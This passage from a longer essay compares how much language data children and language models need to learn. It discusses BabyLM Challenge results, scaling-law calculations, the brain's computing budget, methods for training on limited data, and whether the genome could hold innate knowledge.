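The organisers responded by limiting the total number of words a model could process, including repeats. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, set the limit at 100 million words for Strict-Small and a billion for the other tracks, or about ten passes through the corpus. They considered dozens or hundreds of repeats implausible for a child and wanted teams with little computing power to have a fair chance.

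One baseline was GPT-BERT, retrained under the new limit. The table shows the average language-test scores of the best entry in each track and the best baseline.

| Track | Best entry | Its score | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | Simple Diffusion | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | AMLM-Hard-Decay | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Images and text | BitMar | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Interaction | BLM | 54.4 | 54.1 |

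Simple Diffusion is trained to fill in blanks in text, with anywhere from a few words to nearly all of them missing. AMLM-Hard-Decay is trained with the words it predicts poorly blanked out more often. Only AMLM-Hard-Decay and BLM beat their baselines, and by a point or less. The best baseline gained less than six points from ten times as much text.

The link between computing and scores also mostly disappeared. Charpentier and colleagues found a positive correlation only in the interaction track. They take this as a sign that better methods can improve scores without more computing. But the limit on training passes must also have weakened the link, because it stopped teams from spending computing on hundreds of extra passes.

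A separate prize went to the models that behaved most like people. The tests for it check, for instance, whether human readers slow down at the words a model predicts poorly, and whether the model learns words in roughly the order children do. Among models trained on 10 million words, the one that did best on the language tests scored only 8.4 on these measures, while the best baseline scored 19.8. Evidently, a method that improves a model's performance on language tests can also make it less like a human learner.

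The interaction track tested whether a model learns more when it gets responses to its output, as Rowland and colleagues think children do. A small student model could learn from a larger teacher model, such as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The teacher could correct or grade the student's writing, but could not share its parameters or the probabilities it assigned to words. The student could receive at most 100 million words from all sources and write at most another 100 million.

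In the baseline, the student continued a passage and the teacher rewrote the continuation. The student then trained on the teacher's version and learned to prefer it to its own. In the winning entry, BLM, the student finished a story and the teacher scored it for readability, coherence and creativity. After practicing on under a million words or word parts, the student was better at telling connected stories and keeping track of objects, and its grammar didn't get worse.

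Even so, the organisers concluded that interaction did not yet work as well as ordinary training on text. Comparisons based on word counts are also weaker here, because the teacher, Llama 3, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and its corrections pass on some of what it learned. A child's parents also know far more than the child, but they learned it from a human amount of language.

The image-and-text track attracted a single entry, which did much worse than the baselines on tests with pictures and on tests of language. No 2024 entry had beaten the baselines in this track either. Outside the competition, in a paper for the accompanying workshop, Ganescu and colleagues did beat them, with a model that decides, word by word, how much to rely on the picture. They also argued that the organisers' rules held entrants back by giving them ready-processed images. But another paper in the *Proceedings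 of the First BabyLM Workshop* confirmed that models trained on images and text tend to do worse on tests of language alone. Nobody in the competition has yet shown that pictures reduce the number of words a model needs.

Curriculum learning was again the most popular approach, and its results were slightly better than before. Orderings designed by people still did little. Some teams instead used the model to select examples, choosing those that most influenced its predictions or that it predicted with the least confidence, and this helped. Very small models also seemed to benefit from training on simplified text before the originals, while larger ones did better with a mixture of the two.

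The 2026 round has a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. According to the BabyLM Challenge website, the round has no separate tracks for images or interaction, but teams can now use both in the text tracks. In September, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reported that the best English BLiMP score then posted in the multilingual track was 80.75%. The paper's own model, trained only on French and within the 100-million-word limit, scored 85.97% on a similar test of Quebec French. The French result is useful evidence because nearly all the earlier results are for English.

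### Is speech to children better training text?

Parents speak to young children in short sentences, repeat themselves and talk about what is happening. If this makes language easier to learn, the quality of children's input could explain part of the data gap.

In 2021, Philip Huebner and colleagues trained a small model, BabyBERTa, on 5 million words of speech to children. On Zorro, a grammar test like BLiMP that uses only simple vocabulary, it scored about as well as RoBERTa, which had trained on some 6,000 times as many words.

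Later comparisons mostly found no special advantage in training models on speech to children. Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank (2024) trained models on 29 million words of it, and on similar amounts of subtitles, Wikipedia, the BabyLM mixture and dialogues written by GPT-4. The BabyLM mixture seemed more informative than speech to children. Ordering the conversations by the child's age made little difference, but the models did worse if the sentences within a conversation were out of order. In 2025, Francesca Padovani and colleagues compared speech to children with Wikipedia in English, French and German. The models trained on Wikipedia usually learned more grammar.

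Language models may still benefit from the way parents often say nearly the same thing several times in a row with small changes, as in "Where's the ball? Can you see the ball? Get the ball." Akari Haga and colleagues (2024) added artificial runs of this kind to a training corpus. Scores on BLiMP and GLUE improved, but scores on EWoK did not. The best proportion of these runs in the corpus varied from test to test.

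Feng and his co-authors concluded that children's advantage probably comes from how they learn rather than from better data. Their experiments support this only for the words themselves. A transcript of a conversation about a ball, for example, leaves out the speaker's tone, the sight of the ball, and the fact that the child wanted it.

### Models trained on one family's speech

Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained language models on transcripts from BabyView, the collection of videos from cameras on children's heads. In *Baby Scale*, they describe training a separate model on the speech recorded in each of 20 English-speaking families, then others on mixtures of families and on all 20 together. Each family's transcripts contained between about 1,000 and 725,000 tokens. The full set contained 2.8 million, fewer than an average child in the Denver recordings hears in a year.

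Grammar scores improved with more text. On the grammar test Zorro, where guessing would score 50%, GPT-2 scored an average of 55% when trained on text from a single family, 58% on text from the largest family and 67% on text from all 20 together. GPT-BERT, which won the 2024 challenge, did no better than GPT-2 with the full set, so its advantage may depend on having more text.

Knowledge of meaning grew much more slowly. The correlation between the model's word-similarity scores and people's ratings rose from 0.05 to 0.15. On EWoK, every model scored about 50%, regardless of how much BabyView text it was trained on.

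To test the effect of more text, Feng and colleagues trained the same models on 10 million to 200 million words of GPT-4-generated conversations between adults and children. Scores on all four of their tests rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text, so each doubling added about the same number of points. The models' world knowledge also improved. Feng and colleagues suggest that conversations at home are too limited to teach much about the wider world, which children may instead learn about from books and experiences outside the home.

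Families with similar amounts of text produced models several points apart. The researchers measured 175 features of each dataset and looked for the ones that best predicted the scores. The strongest predictors included:

- how well each word predicts the next;
- how varied the sequences of parts of speech are;
- how much the child and the caregivers say;
- how many separate conversations there are;
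- how far the family's language differs from that of other families.

These results broadly agree with research on children, which links faster learning to varied and interactive speech. But with 175 features and only 25 datasets, some features may seem important only by chance. Several of the strongest features also partly measure dataset size, since a larger dataset contains more of everything, including the child's own talk. The study identifies features worth testing, and an experiment would have to vary them one at a time.

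The researchers also checked whether the models gave higher probabilities to words that children learn early. The two were somewhat related, but the models' probabilities predicted the age at which children learn a word no better than a count of how often the word occurs.

### Learning one child's world

*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, by Feng and Frank, followed in October 2026 and used a larger release of BabyView. Feng and Frank took 100,000 words recorded around each of 16 children, trained nine models per child, and tested every model on new speech from all 16 homes. Models did 0.77 bits per word better on speech from their own child's home, which is equivalent to giving each actual next word about 1.7 times the probability. The advantage was still 0.46 bits on speech recorded 6 to 12 months later.

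Grammar accounted for very little of this advantage. About 95% of it came from words that were missing from the model's training text, though these made up only 6% of the words in the test. They probably included names and household expressions. A simple program that predicts each word by counting what followed the previous four showed almost the same pattern of similarities between homes. On Zorro, differences between the children's models were small compared with those between repeated runs for the same child.

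This helps explain why mixing many children's speech improved prediction without clearly improving grammar. Vocabulary differs a lot from home to home, so a model benefits from training on speech from several homes, but the grammar is much the same.

Feng and Frank also trained models on 25,000 to 3.2 million words. A model trained on only 25,000 words scored 59.4% on Zorro, though it had mainly learned about particular words and their neighbours. The counting program predicted new speech as well as GPT-2 did until the training data reached somewhere between 400,000 and 1.6 million words. The standard scaling law, in which loss falls as a power of the amount of data, failed the checks the researchers had set in advance, so extending such curves down to a toddler's input is likely to produce errors.

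When the datasets were the same size, models generally learned grammar better from real speech than from GPT-4's dialogues for two-year-olds, but they often learned word meanings better from the dialogues. Much of the advantage in grammar came from words such as "ever" and "any", which can appear only in certain kinds of sentence, and the dialogues were better for several other kinds of grammar. *Baby Scale* had suggested that models gain more from extra synthetic text than from extra BabyView speech, but its BabyView text stopped at 2.8 million tokens and its dialogues started at 10 million words.

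### What the models learn and what they lack

A model learns a lot of grammar from a child's ration of words. Warstadt and colleagues accept that the BLiMP benchmark may not fully measure human ability, but they argue that such high scores on it reflect real grammatical knowledge, because linguists use the same kind of sentence pairs to study people.

That knowledge depends heavily on familiar words. Liu and Kim (2026), in *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap*, tested a GPT-2 model trained on 50 million words from the BabyLM corpus. It chose the right verb form 91% of the time in sentences with common words but only 60% with rare ones. For sentences with relative clauses, such as "the dog that chased the cats", it scored 88% with common words and 48% with rare ones, about the same as guessing. Rare words affect people much less in judgements of this kind.

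More text did not remove the problem. A larger GPT-2, trained on a big collection of web pages, scored 96% on verb forms with common words but 71% with rare ones. When Liu and Kim gave the smaller model a separate memory, which let it look up similar passages from its training text, its score on verb forms with rare words rose from 60% to 76%. The passages had to share the sentence structure, and those with only a similar meaning were mostly useless. The brain may also store individual experiences alongside general patterns, which would let a child learn more from a word heard once or twice.

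These models learn much less about the world than about grammar. In 2024, the best score on EWoK, which tests world knowledge, was 58.4%, about eight points above guessing, while the best score on BLiMP, which tests grammar, was 36 points above it. In 2025, with the limit on rereading, EWoK scores were mostly between 50% and 57%. This fits with there being more to learn about the world than about grammar. A rule about verbs applies in thousands of sentences, but a corpus may mention only once or twice that a piano in front of someone is behind them after they turn round.

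Reasoning is also unreliable. In one test, the model reads about people putting things into numbered boxes and taking them out, and has to work out what a box contains at the end. In 2025, some models got worse at this during training before they improved again, which suggests they first relied on a shortcut.

The models also can't learn a new task from examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. When the organisers tried this method on GLUE, the baselines scored no better than chance, so the small models need extra training on each task. In-context learning depends on a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and copies what came next. Research on larger models found that this mechanism develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. A child or a leading chatbot can use a new word after one explanation, but a model trained on a child's ration of words generally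 can't.

Conversation is another weakness. Askari and colleagues (2025) tested whether models notice when someone breaks the usual rules of conversation. For example, a person who answers "food" when asked what they had for lunch is not being informative enough. Models trained on 100 million words did better than those trained on 10 million but fell well short of children.

### How fair is the comparison with a child?

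ELC-BERT's text contained no more words than a teenager might have heard, but the model processed about 44 billion words, counting repeats. At the Denver rate of 12,300 words a day, a person would need nearly 10,000 years to hear that many. Even the billion words allowed since 2025 would take about 220 years.

The organisers first allowed unlimited repeats because people also replay memories, but they later decided that hundreds of repeats went too far. Whether repeats matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. Someone who wants to know how much text a developer needs can ignore them, because rereading uses computing but no new text. Someone who wants to know whether a machine learns as efficiently as a child should count them. With repeats included, ELC-BERT received several hundred times as much language as a child. *Bigger is not always better* (2025), by Wilcox, Hu and colleagues,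 including several of the organisers, makes a similar distinction. It concludes that models can learn robust grammar from a human amount of text, but not yet by methods that a human could plausibly use.

The models also receive text already divided into words or parts of words, while a child has to find the words in continuous sound. Wilcox and colleagues think this advantage is too small to undermine conclusions about grammar. But having the text divided in advance saves the model most of the work that Saffran's infants had to do, so it matters more for claims about learning a language from the start.

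The text itself is a bigger problem for comparisons with toddlers. A 12-year-old reads, so some written text belongs in the 100-million-word corpus. But Strict-Small is a random tenth of the same mixture, which includes Wikipedia, and few three-year-olds encounter much of that. Written text also has more of some constructions that parents seldom use, such as the passive, and a grammar test may include them. So the 80% that ELC-BERT scored with 10 million words doesn't estimate what a toddler's input could teach a model. Models trained on real speech to children have done less well. Yedetore's networks learned the wrong rule for questions from 8.5 million words of it, and the *Baby Scale* models reached 67% on a test with easier vocabulary after 2.8 million tokens.

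## Could bigger models or more computing close the gap?

Most models entered in the BabyLM Challenge have well under a billion parameters, while a human brain has more than 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. Larger models learn more from each token, so a large enough model might need far less text. One way to estimate how much less is to use a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of training data.

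### What an infinitely large model would save

The most widely used scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 together with the Chinchilla model. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.
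- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable.
- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. The exponent a sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from limited data, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as the data grows.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel uses this formula to argue that size can't explain why people need so little data. The argument starts from a compute-optimal model, one whose developers have divided a fixed amount of computing between size and data so as to get the lowest loss. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% bigger has to train on about 1% fewer tokens. At the best division, the gain from a slightly bigger model exactly cancels the harm from slightly less data,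 which happens when:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term, and the two together come to (1 + b/a) × B/D^b. Now let the model grow without limit. Its size term falls to zero, so the data can shrink to a smaller amount, D′, at which the data term alone equals the old total:

B/D′^b = (1 + b/a) × B/D^b

D′/D = (1 + b/a)^(−1/b)

The saving depends only on the two exponents, so it is the same whatever the size of the original model. With DeepMind's published exponents, 0.34 for a and 0.28 for b, an infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less data than the original. Patel rounds this to ten.

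The published exponents were slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the results of about 240 of DeepMind's training runs from a chart. They found that DeepMind's fitting software had stopped before it reached the best constants. The published formula implied about 70 training tokens per parameter for a compute-optimal model, although DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20. The corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, imply about 20, and they reduce the saving from an infinitely large model to about sevenfold.

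A reduction of that size would cut DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion tokens to 4 or 5 trillion. That is still about 20,000 times the 200 million that Patel estimates a person takes in by adulthood. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether".

The constants would have to be very different to change this result. If both exponents equal b, the saving is a factor of 2^(1/b), so a 100,000-fold saving requires b to be about 0.06. Doubling the data would then reduce the data term by only 4%, compared with 22% using Besiroglu's exponent.

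The choice of starting model makes more difference. Developers often train small models on much more text than is compute-optimal, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens. According to the refitted formula, an infinitely large model could match it with about 90 billion tokens, roughly 170 times fewer. But most of that reduction comes from switching to a compute-optimal size, since a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters could already match it with about 640 billion tokens.

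### How far to trust the formula

The calculation applies the formula far outside the range of the experiments behind it. Hoffmann's models had 70 million to 16 billion parameters and were trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. DeepSeek-V4's corpus is 66 times the top of that token range, and a person's 200 million tokens is a twenty-fifth of the bottom.

The ratio of data to model size is even further outside the tested range. A brain with 100 trillion synapses that takes in 200 million tokens has two tokens per million synapses. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the formula described them badly. Those runs had the fewest tokens per parameter, below 0.4, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computing. If that pattern is real, the formula underestimates the loss of huge models trained in the ordinary way on very little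 text.

Scaling laws are fragile in general. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) surveys more than 50 scaling-law papers and shows that choices about training, evaluation and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), however, finds that DeepMind's advice on dividing computing between model size and training data holds under a range of perturbations. That advice is for models whose size is in sensible proportion to their data, and it offers little guidance on infinitely large ones.

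A more specific doubt is that Patel's argument depends on the size and data terms adding up independently, and recent experiments show that they don't. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on between 100 and 400 million tokens, with repeated passes. The original formula implies that having less text should raise every model's loss by the same amount, but in their experiments it raised the loss of bigger models more.

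Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a similar interaction in ordinary training at Meta. They propose a modified formula:

L = (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k + E

In their main experiments, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45. A value of 1 would give the Chinchilla formula. The change made predictions much more accurate at the extremes. For three models larger than any in the fitted data, the average error on one set of runs fell from 5.17% to 0.70%.

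This correction does not strengthen the case for larger models. The power k applies to the whole sum, so it changes neither the best division of computing nor the condition for equal loss, and the expression for D′/D stays the same. With the exponents that Videau and colleagues fitted to their two full sets of runs, an infinitely large model reduces the data needed by a factor of 2.7 on one set and 7.7 on the other, so Patel's limit of about ten still holds.

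This limit applies only to making the model bigger while everything else stays the same. The formula treats every training token as new, so it leaves out any gain from repeating text. Its constants also describe only one training method and one kind of text. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured how much those two factors matter by training small models with every combination of yearly training recipes and yearly text collections from 2019 to 2025. The newer recipes reached the same benchmark scores with 3.7 times less computing, and the newer text with 12 times less. Because compute-optimal training increases model size and data by about the same factor, those gains are very roughly equivalent to having 2 and 3.5 times as much data, respectively.

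Putting people on the curve is also a problem, because the formula compares models at equal loss, which measures next-token prediction, and people are bad at that. The essayist Gwern Branwen points out in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than a person can, though it is far less capable in other ways. An estimate of how much data a model needs to reach a human's loss would therefore not mean much. Patel's "different curve" is a claim about abilities such as learning to drive or program. The calculation shows that making present models bigger would not give them those abilities if they were trained on only as many words as a person encounters.

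### How much computing the brain spends on each word

If one synapse were equivalent to one parameter, the brain would be about 60 times the size of the larger DeepSeek-V4 model and, on Patel's guess of 5 trillion parameters, 20 times the size of a leading closed model. The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that a brain-sized model, with 100 trillion parameters, could match DeepSeek-V4's loss with about 5.8 trillion tokens instead of 33 trillion. An infinitely large model would still need about 4 trillion, so a brain-sized model would already achieve most of the reduction in data possible from increasing model size.

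Nobody knows whether a synapse is equivalent to one parameter. In 2021, David Beniaguev and colleagues needed an artificial network of five to eight layers to imitate a detailed simulation of a single neuron from the cortex, which suggests that counting each synapse as one parameter underestimates the brain. But they didn't test how many neurons it would take to imitate an artificial network. Much of a neuron's detail may also be irrelevant to what the brain computes, just as a transistor's physics is complicated but a computer uses it only as a switch.

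Size matters partly because it determines how much computing goes into each word, and the brain may differ more from a language model in this respect. A common estimate is that matching the brain's work would take about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Eighteen years is about 570 million seconds, so:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 5.7 × 10²³ operations

5.7 × 10²³ operations ÷ 200 million words ≈ 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per word

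Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count. A model with a trillion active parameters therefore needs 6 × 10¹² operations per token. The brain does about 500 times as much computing for each word.

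Over the whole of training, however, a model with a trillion active parameters would need 2 × 10²⁶ operations to process 33 trillion tokens, about 350 times as many as the brain performs in 18 years. The brain's total is only about twice what the same rule gives for GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens from a dataset of about 500 billion. If the estimate for the brain is right, people use a lot of computing per word but not an unusual amount in total.

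Every number in this estimate is uncertain:

- Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, thought 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not to be enough, but the methods he compared mostly gave answers between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷. Over that range, the brain spends between 5 and 50,000 times as much per word as the model.
- Most of the brain's work has nothing to do with words. About four-fifths of its neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. If a hundredth of the computing served language, the ratio would fall from 500 to 5.
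- The 18 years include sleep. Leaving it out would lower the total by about a third, but the brain may use some of that time to go over what it has learned.
- The middle estimate of a person's input by age 18 is 93 million words, which would double the computing per word.
- Companies rarely disclose how many active parameters their best models have. With 100 billion instead of a trillion, the model's figure would be ten times lower.

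Because these uncertainties multiply, the brain might use less computing per word than a leading model does, or tens of thousands of times more. The estimate makes it plausible, but can't show, that people make up for having less data by using more computing.

### A huge network and a small library

Gwern's essay proposes an experiment that would copy the brain's ratio of size to data. Developers would train a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, on only about 100 million words, the same amount as in the BabyLM Challenge.

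An ordinary network would memorise a corpus that small. Gwern suspects that today's language models have the same problem. In this view, training finds the nearest parameter values that predict well, which rely on remembered fragments and statistical shortcuts; a simpler and more general solution exists, but its parameter values are too far away for the small adjustments of normal training to reach.

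The proposal relies on an effect called grokking. Researchers trained a small network on arithmetic problems, and it soon got all of them right while failing on new ones. When they kept training for far longer, it began to solve the new ones too. Gwern attributes this to the pressure to keep parameters small, which eventually made the memorised solution unstable and moved the network to a simpler, general solution.

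To get the same effect in a language model, Gwern would repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter adjustment. High rates would push the network out of its current solution, and low rates would let it settle into a better one. The network would have to be enormous to have smooth routes from one solution to the next. The text would be as varied as possible, with little repetition for the network to memorise.

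Gwern thinks this could explain why we remember almost nothing of early childhood, why we are poor at memorising pages of text, and why children often make new mistakes for a while just before they master something. A network trained this way should also appear to be failing for most of its training, which would explain why nobody has come across it.

By the 6ND rule, training a 100-trillion-parameter model on one pass through 100 million words takes about 8 × 10²² operations, roughly a quarter of what GPT-3's training took. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the parameters would fill 200 terabytes at two bytes each. Gwern suggests starting with small networks and arithmetic, and checking whether errors on the hardest 0.1% of problems fall faster as training grows, which would mean a better scaling exponent and not just a lower initial error.

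Gwern labels the idea "unlikely", and there is hardly any direct evidence for it. Gwern reports essentially no research on training language models with more than 10 trillion parameters, or on using this kind of learning-rate schedule with large models. Experiments with limited text do support one part of the idea, that very large models can learn more from a small corpus if something stops them from memorising it.

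### Getting more out of the same text

The simplest way to use more computing instead of more data is to train on the same text again. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to four passes were almost as good as the same amount of new text. Later passes helped less and less, and under their formula the benefit of repetition levels off at the equivalent of about 16 times the original data. In practice, the loss on unseen text can start rising well before that, because the model begins to memorise the training text.

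*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examines how good a model a developer could train with a fixed amount of text and unlimited computing. The experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, the same as Patel's figure for a person. With ordinary settings, both extra passes over the text and extra parameters eventually made the model worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even when each had its best number of passes.

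The remedy was much stronger weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With it, bigger models kept improving, and the largest one did as well as the ordinary method would with 2.1 times as much text. Extrapolating the curve to an infinitely large model raised that estimate to 2.3 times.

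Kim and colleagues gained more from ensembles. They trained several models on the same text, with different random starting points, and averaged their predictions. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size, possibly because each model picks up different patterns. The best ensemble they trained, five models of 1.4 billion parameters each, gave the same benefit as having 3.75 times as much text. They projected that an unlimited number of models of unlimited size would raise this to 5.17 times. They also kept 83% of the improvement without having to run a whole ensemble, by training one small model on the original text mixed with text written by an ensemble of eight.

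They report a larger figure, 17.5-fold, for extra training in mathematics. Eight copies of a Llama model, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three tests, compared with 39.2% for a copy trained once on the full 73 billion. But Meta had already trained the original model on trillions of tokens, and the eight copies used improved settings while the single copy used standard ones. The result is useful to a developer who is short of specialist text, but it doesn't measure how much data a model needs to learn from scratch.

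Besides using strong weight decay, Xu and colleagues trained their models to predict the next token in copies of the text with random tokens hidden, which makes it harder to rely on memorised phrases. Adding this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. They also tested a claim that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in hidden tokens, make much better use of limited text. Under the usual settings, a diffusion model beat an ordinary one, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage came from poor tuning of the ordinary model.

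Other methods create new training material. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, a program finds pairs of related documents in the corpus. A model learns to write one document of each pair from the other, then writes new documents to add to the corpus. The new text presents the same ideas differently, so a later model can learn connections that it might miss when training on each document separately. Yang and colleagues trained models of 3 and 6 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Compared with repeating the original text, the method produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much real text produced. If scores rise with the logarithm of the data, that equals the improvement from at most about six times as much real text.

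Lee and colleagues (2026) went further and first trained a model on data that contains no language. They used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that each change according to a fixed rule based on their neighbours. The sequences came from many randomly chosen rules, so the model could predict what came next only by working out the rule. After 160 million tokens of this, it learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Starting instead with 1.6 billion tokens of web text helped less. Most of the benefit was in the attention layers, the parts of the network that connect each token to earlier ones, which suggests that the model had learned to look for rules in general.

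Entrants in the NanoGPT Slowrun, a contest run by the research company Q Labs, have combined several of these methods. They get 100 million tokens of web text and as much computing as they like, and the lowest loss on held-out text wins. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported in March that an ensemble of 1.8-billion-parameter models, 18 billion parameters in total, had done as well as a standard model would with a billion tokens. This tenfold saving in data came within a few weeks of the contest's start. Some of it may be specific to the test, since entrants compete on a single score.

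Savings outside language can be larger. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied one recipe for training on repeated data to three kinds of scientific data. Compared with an established method in each field, the recipe was equivalent to having up to 56 times as much data for molecules and 24 times as much for both DNA and crystal structures. These gains depend on how good the established methods were, and chemists have probably had less reason than language-model developers to tune theirs. The results still show that repeated data can help with more than English text.

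The most striking examples of computing replacing data come from games. EfficientZero V2 (Wang et al., 2024) learns to predict how a game will respond and uses those predictions to plan. After the equivalent of two hours' play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human score. It did very badly at a few games that need patient exploration, scoring about 100 points on Private Eye against a human's 70,000. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulation of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised inside it. It learned to mine diamonds without practising in the real game, and did better than earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. Nobody has yet shown that practice inside a learned simulation saves nearly as much data for language, where the simulation would have to cover everything people talk about.

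### Adding up the savings

For language, the table gives each gain as how many times more text the comparison method would need for the same result.

| Method | Multiple of data | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Infinitely large model, one pass | 7 to 8.5 | Calculated from the Chinchilla formula |
| Four passes through the text | almost 4 | Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments |
| Strong weight decay and a larger model | 2.1 | Trained by Kim and colleagues |
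| The same, with an ensemble | 3.75 | Trained by Kim and colleagues |
| The same, with unlimited computing | 5.17 | Projected by Kim and colleagues |
| Hiding random tokens | 1.3 | Estimated by Xu and colleagues |
| Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining | up to about 6 | Rough conversion from test scores |
| Cellular automata first | 1.4 to 1.6 | Speed of later learning |
| Slowrun contest entry | 10 | Reported by Q Labs |

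Many of these gains can't be multiplied together. The Slowrun entry already uses large models and an ensemble, so its factor of 10 includes much of the gain from size. Multiplying that 10 by 1.3 for hidden tokens, 1.5 for cellular automata and 6 for synthetic documents gives a generous total of about 120. Nobody has combined all four, and their gains probably overlap.

At the middle estimate, a person has taken in 124 million tokens by age 18, and DeepSeek-V4's corpus is about 270,000 times as large. Dividing that ratio by 120 still leaves more than 2,000. The Slowrun's 100 million tokens are slightly fewer than that person's total, and the winning methods made them as useful as a billion. A billion tokens is roughly a tenth of the text that OpenAI collected for GPT-2 in 2019.

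It is also unclear how the savings would change with much more text. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found that loss fell at nearly the same rate for all their methods, with exponents between 0.23 and 0.24. If that continues, the better methods would reduce the data needed by about the same factor for a developer with trillions of tokens as for one with millions. Gwern's proposal requires loss to fall faster as the amount of text grows.

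More computing of the same kind wouldn't help much. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained probably used about 7 × 10¹¹ operations for each token of original text, counting all five models and every pass, while the brain uses roughly several thousand times more. But they project a saving of only 5.17 with unlimited computing, so using thousands of times more for larger models and ensembles would raise the saving from 3.75 to about 5. If people learn from so few words by thinking harder about each one, the extra computing must go into something other than a bigger network or more copies of it. One candidate is the kind of practice that game-playing systems do in their own simulations.

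## How much of the human advantage is knowledge already in place?

People may also need little data because they already know a lot before a lesson begins. Some of that knowledge could come from evolution and some from earlier experience. A language model starts pretraining with random parameters and has to learn everything from its corpus. If this difference explains the data gap, the gap should shrink when people can't use what they know, or when a machine starts with prior knowledge.

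### Evolution as pretraining

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019) that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. Spiders can hunt from birth, and a colt can walk within hours. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another deer mouse species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

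Zador describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns from its own experience. In the outer loop, evolution favours the genomes of animals that leave more offspring, and over hundreds of millions of years it has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals. An artificial network's training has to accomplish what both loops do. On this view, comparing a model's trillions of tokens with a child's millions of words is unfair, because the child's total leaves out the outer loop.

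But whatever evolution passes on has to fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to specify:

3.1 billion × 2 bits = 6.2 billion bits ≈ 0.78 gigabytes

Zador rounds this up to 1 gigabyte. Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives 3 gigabytes, about the size of a file that uses a whole byte for each letter. The correct, smaller figure strengthens Patel's argument that the genome is too small to hold a pretrained network. At one byte per parameter, the larger DeepSeek-V4 model takes up 1.6 terabytes, about 2,000 times as much as the genome.

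Little of the genome is specific to the brain. Only 1 to 2% of it codes for proteins, though other parts control when and where genes are active. In 2014, Chris Rands and colleagues estimated that natural selection preserves about 8% of the genome, or roughly 60 megabytes. That includes the instructions for the liver and the immune system as well as the brain.

Zador also calculates how many bits it would take to list the brain's connections. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing the targets of 100 trillion synapses would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome can hold. A genome could hold such a list only for a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, and listing its connections the same way would take about 7 kilobytes.

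Evolution therefore can't have given us a trained network. It could still have saved us a great deal of data, because a short rule can replace a huge number of examples. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that all of English syntax takes less than a thousand bits, so even an inborn grammar would fit easily in the genome.

Zador thinks the genome mostly holds rules for wiring the brain. Young rats, for example, form a mental map the first time they explore outside the nest. They are born with the tendency to make maps, but form each one from experience. Engineers have built a similar rule into convolutional networks, which look for the same patterns in every part of an image. If such a network learns to recognise a cat in one corner, it doesn't have to relearn this for the others.

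The genome could also specify how the brain learns. The program that trains a language model is tiny compared with the genome's 0.78 gigabytes, so a much better learning method would also fit in the genome.

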